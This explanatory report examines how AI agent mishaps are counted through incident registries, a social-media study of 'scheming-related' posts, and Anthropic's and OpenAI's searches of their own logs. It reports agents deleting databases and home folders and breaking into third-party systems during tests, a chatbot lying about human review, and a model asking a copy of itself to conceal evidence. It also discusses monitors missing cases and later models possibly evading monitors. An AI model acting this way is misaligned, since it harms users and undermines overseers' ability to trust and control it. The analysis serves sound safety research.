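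The 24% share of records involving realized harm also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. The largest source, a security researcher's website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving realized harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%, because they supplied about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harms. Kumar and colleagues don't offer 40% as a better estimate. The test shows how much the result depends on who publishes. A company that openly discloses its security flaws will account for more of the registry than one that doesn't.

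One curator assigned or settled the registry's labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked them, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The team's employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear. Kumar and colleagues disclose this conflict and warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

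### Do more autonomous agents do more harm?

The registry seems to show that harm rises steeply with autonomy. It rates each event by how independently the agent acted, from an assistant that responds to its user to a fully autonomous system that acts without anyone approving its steps. The share of records with realized harm rises from 8% to 54%:

| Autonomy | Records | With realized harm | From field attacks or safety failures |
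|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval required | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The last column rises almost in step with the share of harmful records. Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw and reported it before anyone was hurt, while most records about fully autonomous systems come from actual attacks and accidents. Among field attacks and safety failures alone, the harmful share does not rise steadily. It is 6 of 7 for assistants, 2 of 2 where the agent needed approval, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones.

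Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. Using the full catalogue, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the steep rise disappeared. But some of these figures rest on only one or two records, too few for precise comparisons.

Autonomy may still affect the risk. An agent that can act without approval may cause accidents that a supervised one would not, and those accidents would enter the registry as safety failures. Adjusting for the disclosure route would then remove part of autonomy's effect. Testing whether autonomy increases the risk would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy and the number that went wrong, and the registry contains neither.

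### What a recorded case can prove

The maintainers of these databases don't generally claim that they are complete. Atherton and McGregor describe theirs as a selective record, and the OECD says its entries probably represent only a subset of incidents worldwide. The databases can still be useful, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen.

Recorded cases can also reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. None of the registry's 92 safety failures involved an attacker, and some involved agents running destructive commands during ordinary work. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would learn nothing about that risk.

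Mengesha and colleagues make a further claim for the databases. Because so many harms go unreported, they argue, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound on the true number. Whether this holds depends on how many cases are missing. Suppose that a share p of mishaps gets into a database, that each of these produces d entries on average, and that a share f of all entries is false. The number of entries stays at or below the true number of mishaps as long as

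p ≤ (1 − f) / d

The registry's 602 candidates described 487 distinct events, so d was about 1.24 before duplicates were merged. Suppose a tenth of the entries were also false (an invented figure). The lower bound would then hold as long as the registry recorded no more than 73% of mishaps, which seems safe to assume for almost any kind of agent mishap. In the OECD's self-harm entries for 2025, 77 entries covered three individual cases, or about 26 entries per case. With that much repetition, the bound would fail if more than about 4% of cases were recorded.

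Duplicates are therefore most likely to push a count above the true total where coverage is best. If journalists report nearly every wiped database at a well-known company, a monitor that counts each incident twice will show more deletions than took place. For overwritten files, the count is almost certainly a valid lower bound, but it may be too low to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, estimated that chatbots mishandled about 4 million US conversations about self-harm in 2025, so even the uncorrected count of 77 entries was far below the total.

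The registry gives a better lower bound on agent mishaps than either news-based database, because its curators removed duplicates and required a source. Counting only the records with high-confidence evidence leaves 70 of the 81 realized harms. A few of these may still be wrong, since a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim, and the curators marked some of the agents' roles as debatable.

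The true number is probably much higher. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched the issue trackers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents. Its definition differs from the registry's, so some of the 547 may not count as mishaps. But the count covers only one website and one kind of agent, and includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

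## Does a rise in posts about misbehaving agents mean more misbehaviour?

Someone who would never file a bug report may still post a screenshot on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used such posts from X to count incidents of AI systems misbehaving. It found 65 between 12 October and 12 November 2025, and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue", but the number could also have risen because more people used agents or because users became keener to post about them.

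### What counts as scheming?

Researchers use "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the AI system's user, developer or deployer intended, and the pursuit is covert if the system hides what it is doing. Few posts could show both, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes misaligned or covert behaviour alone and anything that might be a precursor to scheming.

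This category only partly overlaps with mishaps. It includes two mishaps in which Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work, and Google's coding agent Antigravity, told to clear a cache, wiped a whole drive of photographs and client files. But it also includes the chatbot Grok telling a user for months that human teams were reviewing suggested edits, when no such review existed. Grok's deception wasn't a mishap, because it didn't destroy, damage, expose or enter anything.

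The count of scheming-related incidents should exclude ordinary accidents. Under the scoring instructions, doubtful cases count as mundane errors, so Gupta's lost files, which followed from a failed command, would probably not have qualified. The boundary isn't sharp, since the Antigravity deletion also looks like a misunderstanding. Even so, scheming-related incidents could become more common while mishaps became rarer, or the other way round.

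Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents over five months, but a stricter definition gives a much smaller number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its intended scope and used some deception.

### Why search social media?

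Posts are useful partly because researchers can collect them within minutes. Incident databases can take weeks or months to add a case, and the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Posts also come from ordinary use, whereas a model in a laboratory test may recognise the test and behave differently. Outsiders can collect posts without an AI company's cooperation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many cases that the AI Incident Database lacks, though the database uses a different definition.

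X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the search probably finds coding agents more easily than, say, AI systems in hospitals or schools. Employees and less technical users are probably under-represented too. These gaps affect the total more than the trend, because a constant reporting probability cancels out when one month's count is divided by another's. They distort the trend only if they grow or shrink, for example if agents spread from programmers to office workers who don't use X.

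Fake posts are another problem. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, nobody can doctor a conversation shared through a chatbot's own link. But much of what agents do happens outside such conversations, so the evidence is often a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, but otherwise relied on a model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible evidence.

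### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for misbehaviour or alarm (from "sandbagging" to "mess" and "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420.

Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

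Software merged the posts by first grouping those with similar wording, then combining groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days. This worked well for famous cases. For example, it merged 112 posts about OpenClaw deleting the emails of Summer Yue, the safety director at Meta, into one incident. It was less reliable when different people had similar accidents. It merged six separate deletions by Claude, which a later review had to split up.

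The review also made mistakes. It counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although two described the same deletion of a production database during a code freeze and two described the same wiped codebase. The database deletion appears to be Lemkin's, which happened in July 2025. If so, an event from before the study began was counted twice, once in October and once in December. A handful of such errors can't explain a fivefold rise, but they show that the dates in this count are those of the posts rather than the incidents.

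### How reliable are the scores?

Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified, with a score of 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A score of 5 means that the post shows clear evidence and that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

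Requiring a score of 6 instead of 5 would have cut the total to 182. Because so many cases scored exactly 5, the count also depends on how well users document what they saw. If people attached fuller transcripts in February than in October, some cases that would once have scored 4 would have scored 5, even if agents behaved as before. Repeating the comparison with only the 182 stronger cases would be a useful test.

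Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring on 52 posts that two human experts also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the gap between ratings, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of nine models, and was also the most consistent when rescoring the same posts.

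This doesn't show that the model judges better than the experts. The consensus was usually the average of their two scores. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, which makes the consensus easier to agree with than either expert alone.

The check also reveals little about false positives in the full collection. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified and some posts that showed none. In the full collection, only about one post in 205 scored 5 or more. Suppose the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 500 unsuitable posts. A test on 52 posts would probably miss this, but about 365 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, or two in every five, would be false positives.

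### A fivefold rise, taken apart

To judge whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incidents with two larger sets of posts from X:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

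Statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the rise in incidents. A constant rate of scoring errors can't explain it either. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were errors, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 errors in the last month, leaving some 208 incidents unexplained. So people did share much more evidence that the model scored as credible.

The identity for comparing two counts can show what this might mean for the agents themselves. Here r is the rate of scheming-related incidents per unit of use, in place of the mishap rate:

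4.9 = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (p₂/p₁)

Suppose that the probability of reporting rose 1.7-fold, in line with the screened posts. Use and the incident rate together then account for the remaining factor of 4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9. If the use of agents doubled, the incident rate rose about 1.4-fold. If use tripled, the rate did not rise at all. The next table gives the change in the incident rate for other invented combinations, where 1 means no change:

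| Growth in reporting | Use doubled | Use tripled | Use quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.7-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The rate could have nearly doubled or halved, but the total number of incidents, which is use multiplied by the rate, rose in every one of these cases. The total could have stayed the same only if users had become almost five times as likely to post convincing evidence within about four months, which seems unlikely, though not impossible. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that AI systems misbehaved more often in total, but weak evidence that a given run became more likely to go wrong.

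Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no data on how much agents were used, and they list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes of the rise in posts. Use could plausibly have tripled over the period they studied. The number of Codex users grew even faster in the first half of 2026, although that is one product and mostly a later period.

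### Is 1.7 the right correction?

The 1.7 is a poor measure of how reporting changed, because the screened posts include reports of misbehaviour. If agents misbehaved twice as often and users' habits stayed the same, there would be more of these posts, and dividing by 1.7 would remove part of the increase the researchers were trying to measure. In the extreme case, where every screened post is an honest first-hand report and users' habits never change, the whole 1.7 comes from changes in how much people use agents and how often the agents misbehave.

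Reposts also inflate the figure. The researchers merged posts about the same event when they counted incidents, but not when they counted screened posts. A viral story can therefore add hundreds of screened posts but only one incident.

Other changes would make 1.7 too low. The identity depends on the chance that someone who sees an agent misbehave will post a screenshot good enough to score 5, and that chance could have grown much faster than general talk about AI. After a few such posts went viral, users knew that a screenshot of an agent's confession could attract a large audience and knew what to capture.

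Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tried a more elaborate adjustment, controlling for the daily volume of both larger sets of posts. They estimated that daily incidents grew by about 47% a month before this adjustment. Growth was still statistically significant afterwards, but their coefficient implies a slower pace of about 27% a month. This adjustment has the same weakness, since it relies on the same posts to measure reporting.

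### The OpenClaw explanation

A video critique, as summarised by Summify, attributes the rise mainly to the public launch of OpenClaw on 25 January 2026 and to the way reporting works on social media. The timing fits, because the number of incidents began to climb in late January. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list OpenClaw among the new products of the period, though they date it to November 2025. But their list also includes new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of their examples involve Claude, Gemini or Codex, so OpenClaw probably explains only part of the rise. Splitting the monthly counts by product would show how much of the rise it explains.

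Even if the critics are right about OpenClaw, AI systems may still have become more likely to misbehave on average. Suppose that one run in 100,000 goes wrong with existing agents, and one in 10,000 with a new agent that has access to people's email. If the new agent takes over a tenth of all runs, the average rises from 1 to 1.9 per 100,000, nearly doubling even though no product has got worse. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected marketing hype to cause this kind of shift by leading people to use AI for riskier and riskier tasks.

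Other critics object to the word "scheming". Sify, a technology site, argued that no AI is scheming, cheating or lying, and that the companies' own conduct deserves the attention instead. A year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on AI scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They compared this research with early attempts to teach apes language, which failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and unclear standards of evidence.

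Cases collected from real use avoid the complaint that laboratory tests are contrived, but they don't show why an agent acted as it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability could explain the most serious harms they found, including the deleted databases. The cause matters less for a count of mishaps, because a deleted database is a mishap whether the agent was scheming or had misread its instructions.

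### The count fell, then rose again

The think tank kept collecting posts through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives figures from the observatory's August report. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August, it recorded 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

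The winter's rapid growth did not continue. June averaged about 5.3 incidents a day, half the March peak. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month from 10 a day in the study's last month, there would have been nearly 70 a day by late July.

The fall is as hard to interpret as the rise. Codex was gaining users quickly that spring, so agent use had probably grown by June. If it had, the incident rate, the reporting probability or both must have dropped. Newer models may have behaved better, or users may have tired of posting about OpenClaw. The July increase might reflect worse behaviour, more use or more attention. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes growing concern at the time about agents' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. That concern could have made users more willing to report what they saw.

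Eastern Eye also reports that most incidents caused no significant harm, but that the observatory was rating a growing share as more severe. Growth in use alone could explain a rise in the number of severe incidents but not in their share, because if people use agents twice as much for the same kinds of task, severe and mild incidents should both double. The share could rise if people shifted towards riskier tasks, or if they got bored of posting about minor rule-breaking and posted only about the dramatic cases.

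The OECD's monitor then listed the July count itself as an incident. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is the entry on the observatory's figures, and it includes a machine-written note that the news article describes multiple realized harms. More than 300 incidents in the observatory's count therefore appear as one incident in the OECD's monitor, and any that had already reached the news may be there twice.

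## What do providers find in their own logs that nobody reported?

Bug reports, news stories and posts on X all depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. A provider can also search its logs, which exist whether or not anyone complains. OpenAI found that automated review of its internal coding agents flagged everything employees had reported and more. The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Anthropic, which searched its records of past tests in July 2026 and then had to repeat the search.

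### A search that a competitor prompted

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began checking on 23 July whether Claude had ever done something similar. By the next day they had found three break-ins to real organisations among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

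These were cybersecurity tests, not customer use. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional target to attack and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude causes damage when working for customers, who seldom ask it to break into systems.

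Since the tests had no customers, only the victims could have complained. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed both cases.

In one case, the security systems of PyPI, a public repository of Python code, did remove malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. This took about an hour, and by then 15 real systems had installed the software. PyPI had evidently detected a harmful upload, but it may not have known that an AI agent was responsible until Anthropic got in touch. A victim's own security records can likewise list an AI agent's mishap as an ordinary attack.

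The earliest of the three break-ins dates from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before a competitor's announcement in July gave it a reason to look. The company concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). A company's confirmation doesn't show how it learned of the break-in. The company may have found it in its own logs or heard about it from a victim or a testing partner.

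### The batch that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR when they found a set that the July search had left out. Anthropic explains in its September report that it had relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The models in the missing set had also had internet access. In one transcript from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a fourth break-in.

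According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to stop, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then got into a third party's system, read personal information about one person and continued until it ran out of computing budget.

Anthropic found that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A reviewer who searched for passages where the model doubted its target would have found very little.

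Anthropic still had the January log about seven months later. Under its 30-day default for keeping customers' inputs and outputs, the January and April logs would have been deleted before anyone began to search.

### 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

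That wording means there may be milder cases, which the total of four doesn't include. The total also leaves out an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The four are only the serious break-ins that Anthropic found in the records it searched, and the total for Claude is at least five.

Finding the four known cases again is only weak evidence that the search worked. Its designers already knew what those cases looked like, and a search that misses one break-in in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

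The result also applies only to the kind of failure that the first stage could detect. If an agent deleted the wrong folder on a machine with no internet connection, the transcript might contain no web address, in which case Claude would never have read it. The search therefore provides no evidence about how common such deletions were.

The second stage relied on a model's judgement, and automated checks can disagree about whether the same log contains a mishap. Anthropic tested whether several such checks would have caught the three incidents from its July report. The filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which examines a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

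### How rare were the break-ins?

The three incidents in the July report involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, because four runs attacked the same company. Adding the January case makes seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the larger collection contains a great many runs in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, although the models had done nothing differently.

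Neither figure measures how Claude behaves when it can break into a real system. That rate would have to be calculated over only the runs in which a model had an open connection and couldn't complete the exercise by legitimate means. Anthropic later simulated a similar situation in a test with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Mishaps can be extremely rare in a company's logs because dangerous situations seldom arise, even if the model often does harm in those situations.

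Anthropic changed its account even though it had the complete logs. The July report attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up and said the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not, and it regretted making such strong claims about their beliefs. The September report also lists deleted records among the damage in the case with four runs, while the July report described only the data that the model extracted or could reach. Someone who coded the case in July would have recorded that data was exposed but not that any was destroyed.

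### What OpenAI measured before the complaints

In July 2026 several users complained that Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, had deleted their files or databases. Unlike in Anthropic's tests, the people affected were ordinary users, and OpenAI had already published some measurements of its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes a test in which the agent had to finish its task without overwriting a user's changes and data that OpenAI had put in its way. Sol, one of the new models, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The smallest new model scored 0.73. Part of the difference may come from extra instructions to be careful, which OpenAI used when testing and releasing earlier models but no longer relied on for GPT-5.6.

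eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* summed up the result as the new model being somewhat more likely to alter unrelated files. That is fair as a comparison between models. But a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that Sol overwrites something in 17% of everyday tasks, since few everyday tasks have obstacles that a tester put there on purpose.

A second measurement is closer to real work. OpenAI took the beginnings of past coding sessions by its own staff and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from the same points. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each model's final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Another model simulated the tools, so these sessions destroyed nothing. When OpenAI had a model pick the real session from a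 pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart, but the accompanying text gives no percentages and says only that absolute rates were low. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* says the card reports destructive behaviour at rates of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, or about one in 5,300 and one in 33,000. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the rate for circumventing restrictions as about 0.25%, or one in 400. Vaughan's and Zvi's figures don't conflict, because level 3 includes several kinds of behaviour, some of which destroy nothing.

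### One in 5,300 what?

OpenAI's monitor rated whole turns, and one turn can contain many actions. This weakens Vaughan's argument that a heavy user who triggers thousands of agent actions a day is bound to suffer a destructive event within a working week. Suppose a developer's agent runs 2,000 commands a day over 50 turns. If 0.019% were the rate per command, the developer could expect about two destructive events in a five-day week. If it is the rate per turn, she could expect about one every 21 weeks.

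Even the second estimate would apply only to people who use the model as OpenAI's staff do. Staff commonly use its highest reasoning settings. OpenAI suspects that these settings make the model more persistent and partly explain the increase. It describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers.

Some of the apparent increase could also come from better detection. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. In a separate test on destructive actions, it found that Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier for a monitor to catch. The company warned that the result showed "increased observability, not necessarily increased incidence". The same effect in the simulated sessions would raise the number of cases found even if both models deleted data equally often. How much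 it contributed there is unknown, but the lower score in the overwrite test suggests that detection isn't the whole explanation.

OpenAI reports increases of similar size in real use by its staff. In one example, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger one). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others and ran a destructive cleanup on them. It later acknowledged that work on one of those machines might have been lost. Outsiders know about this mishap because OpenAI chose to include it in the card.

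The monitor rated the simulated sessions without waiting for anyone to notice a problem, so the true rate there could be higher than 0.25% if the monitor missed cases, or lower if it flagged harmless ones. Zvi calls the figure a kind of lower bound because users sometimes don't discover what an agent has done. That would be a good reason to distrust a count of complaints, but it doesn't apply to these sessions.

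### A handful of reports

The best-known complaint came from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Sol was doing a cleanup task in Codex when a second agent, assigned to review the work, deleted most of the files in Shumer's home folder before he stopped it. Days later, according to Slashdot, the software engineer Bruno Lemos posted on X that Sol had deleted his entire production database. A third developer, Joey Kudish, also reported losing files.

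The AI Incident Database has an entry for Shumer's files alone, while OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry for losses that multiple developers reported, so neither is a count of the deletions.

OpenAI's first explanation of the file deletions didn't include a count of unreported cases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports", as quoted by Willison (2026) on 16 July. His wording suggests that the investigation started from complaints. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI called the problem extremely rare and expected to publish a post-mortem within days. To establish how rare the problem is across all runs, OpenAI would need to search its logs for the same fault in sessions that nobody complained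 about.

Sottiaux found that the deletions most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to their machine and ran it without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain folders. The agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Others strengthened "most commonly" when they repeated it. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that the fault almost always occurred in this mode, and Vaughan wrote that every reported incident did. The difference affects any count of the deletions, because searching full-access runs for one faulty command would find them all only if they all had the same cause. A mistake with the home folder doesn't obviously explain how Lemos lost a production database.

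Reports of similar losses had also reached OpenAI before GPT-5.6 existed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on the company's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 described asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. Codex instead started deleting everything on the C: drive, and the user lost 700 GB. The user noticed only when error messages appeared about files that Codex wasn't allowed to delete. This case came months before the July posts and attracted far less attention.

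Vaughan reports that OpenAI released an update to Codex on 16 July that recognised more kinds of dangerous deletion commands. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists further changes, including additional safety training and an instruction not to reuse system settings such as HOME. By 20 August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) had reported, citing The Decoder, that Codex now checked the target of a deletion before carrying it out.

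These changes could make OpenAI's records more informative than users' posts. If a check blocks a deletion, the user loses nothing and has no reason to complain, but the blocked command can still leave a record. OpenAI could count these records to estimate how often its agent makes the mistake, including on machines where it does no damage.

### Was the deletion wanted?

Agents routinely delete files because people want them to. The command that removes an old test folder may be identical to the one that removes somebody's only copy of a thesis. Telemetry that records only that a deletion succeeded can't distinguish the two cases.

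A full log helps because it includes the user's instructions. In the case of the virtual machines, a reader can see that the user named three machines and the agent chose others. But many requests are vaguer. If a user asks an agent to tidy a project, the log may not show whether the user considered an old draft clutter.

Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which an agent was rewriting a program in another language. The agent decided that the rewrite was complete enough and asked to delete the original project, and Codex's automatic review approved the request. That deletion could look like an authorised cleanup in the company's data, but the user's complaint identifies it as a mishap.

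Providers therefore still need complaints even if they log everything. They could use both by drawing a random sample of large deletions from the logs and asking the users whether they had wanted those deletions. This would annoy some users, and some wouldn't know the answer, but it would reach people who had never thought of complaining.

### What happened after the run?

A log normally ends when the agent stops working, but whether a deletion becomes a lasting loss depends on what happens later on the user's machine, such as whether a backup works. According to the monitor's summary of the virtual machines, work may have been lost, and an investigator would have to ask the employee to find out. The forum user planned to try recovery software on the damaged drive, and the log of the original run couldn't show whether that succeeded.

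Logs can make the damage look larger or smaller than it was. Lemkin and PocketOS both recovered their data after the agent had finished, so their logs would show a wiped database and no recovery. Gupta's agent destroyed his files with move commands that appeared to work, so a system that looked for error messages could have missed the destruction.

If a product keeps its logs only in the user's home folder, an agent that wipes the folder may delete the logs too. The provider would then have only the data the product had already sent back.

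### Runs that the search never reached

The batch Anthropic missed contained a break-in, even though the company owned the records and was looking for exactly that kind of event. The gaps are larger for customers' runs, and partly deliberate. In a related study of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI analysed only those from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations that involved images or other media.

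Leaving people out for privacy reasons is proper, but it can bias the result. If companies with valuable databases were more likely than hobbyists to withhold their data, the provider would see many lost holiday photos and few wiped production systems, which is roughly the opposite of what newspapers report. Providers also can't see agents that people run entirely on their own computers with downloaded models.

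The remaining runs can reveal only the failures that the search recognises. OpenAI's monitor was built to find misaligned behaviour, which it identified from the model's reasoning. Sottiaux called the deletion of home folders "an honest mistake". In such a run, the reasoning may mention only clearing out a temporary folder, so a monitor that relies on it could miss the deletion. Zvi similarly objects that a monitor looking for signs of bad intent in the reasoning will screen out other kinds of failure. An agent that overwrites one of two files with the same name leaves even less evidence in its reasoning, because it never notices the loss.

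When models change, the count can change in ways that are hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated Sol before its release and credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use with revealing relevant incidents. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models produced far fewer findings, because those models might have learned to evade the monitors.

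## Who can see the logs of an AI agent?

Four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion: PocketOS itself, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. In a run like this, each party can normally see only part of what happened:

| Party | Would normally see | Would normally miss |
|---|---|---|
| User at the keyboard | The instructions, the agent's messages, and whether the result was wanted | Steps the agent took while nobody was watching |
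| Deployer (PocketOS) | Its own data and backups, and its customers' complaints | Records on the servers of the other companies |
| Maker of the agent product (Cursor) | Instructions, tool calls and results that pass through its servers, plus telemetry | What happened to the data after the run |
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Text sent to the model and the model's replies, including the commands it asked for | Any effect of a command that never came back to the model as text |
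| Host (Railway) | The deletion request, the token that authorised it, and the state of the storage | The conversation that led to the request |
| Regulator | What companies hand over, by law or on request | Everything else |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, and what a company agrees to share | Most private logs |

Settings and contracts can change this. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model behind it, so it can hold two of these sets of records. One person can also fill several roles. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent he had built around Claude to connect to his desktop computer. He walked away and forgot about it, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris was the agent's user, deployer and maker, so he held nearly all the evidence. Outsiders know about the case because he posted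 about it on X.

### The command and the damage

Until Crane complained, the deletion probably looked in Railway's records like a customer clearing out an old project. Anthropic would normally have received the text of the model's deletion request, but it could not see Railway's backups. If each company had counted mishaps from its own records alone, Railway might have counted none and Anthropic a permanent loss.

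Combining such records requires a way to match them, such as the exact time of the request. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store logs with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for the user and the session. In 2025, however, they found no secure system through which organisations could share detailed incident data. Matching records would therefore usually require several companies to cooperate after a complaint.

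Even the company that runs the agent may not see everything the agent touched. When an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots. Ezell and colleagues point out that these may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. OpenAI's agent Operator used its own browser instead of the user's, so OpenAI could access more of this information. When an agent uses the user's browser, the user may be the only person who knows which accounts the agent could use and which software was on the machine.

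### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues describe the information needed to work out why an agent went wrong. They divide the possible causes into the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors in carrying it out, such as overlooking a warning. They say that activity logs, system documentation and tool records could help to tell these causes apart.

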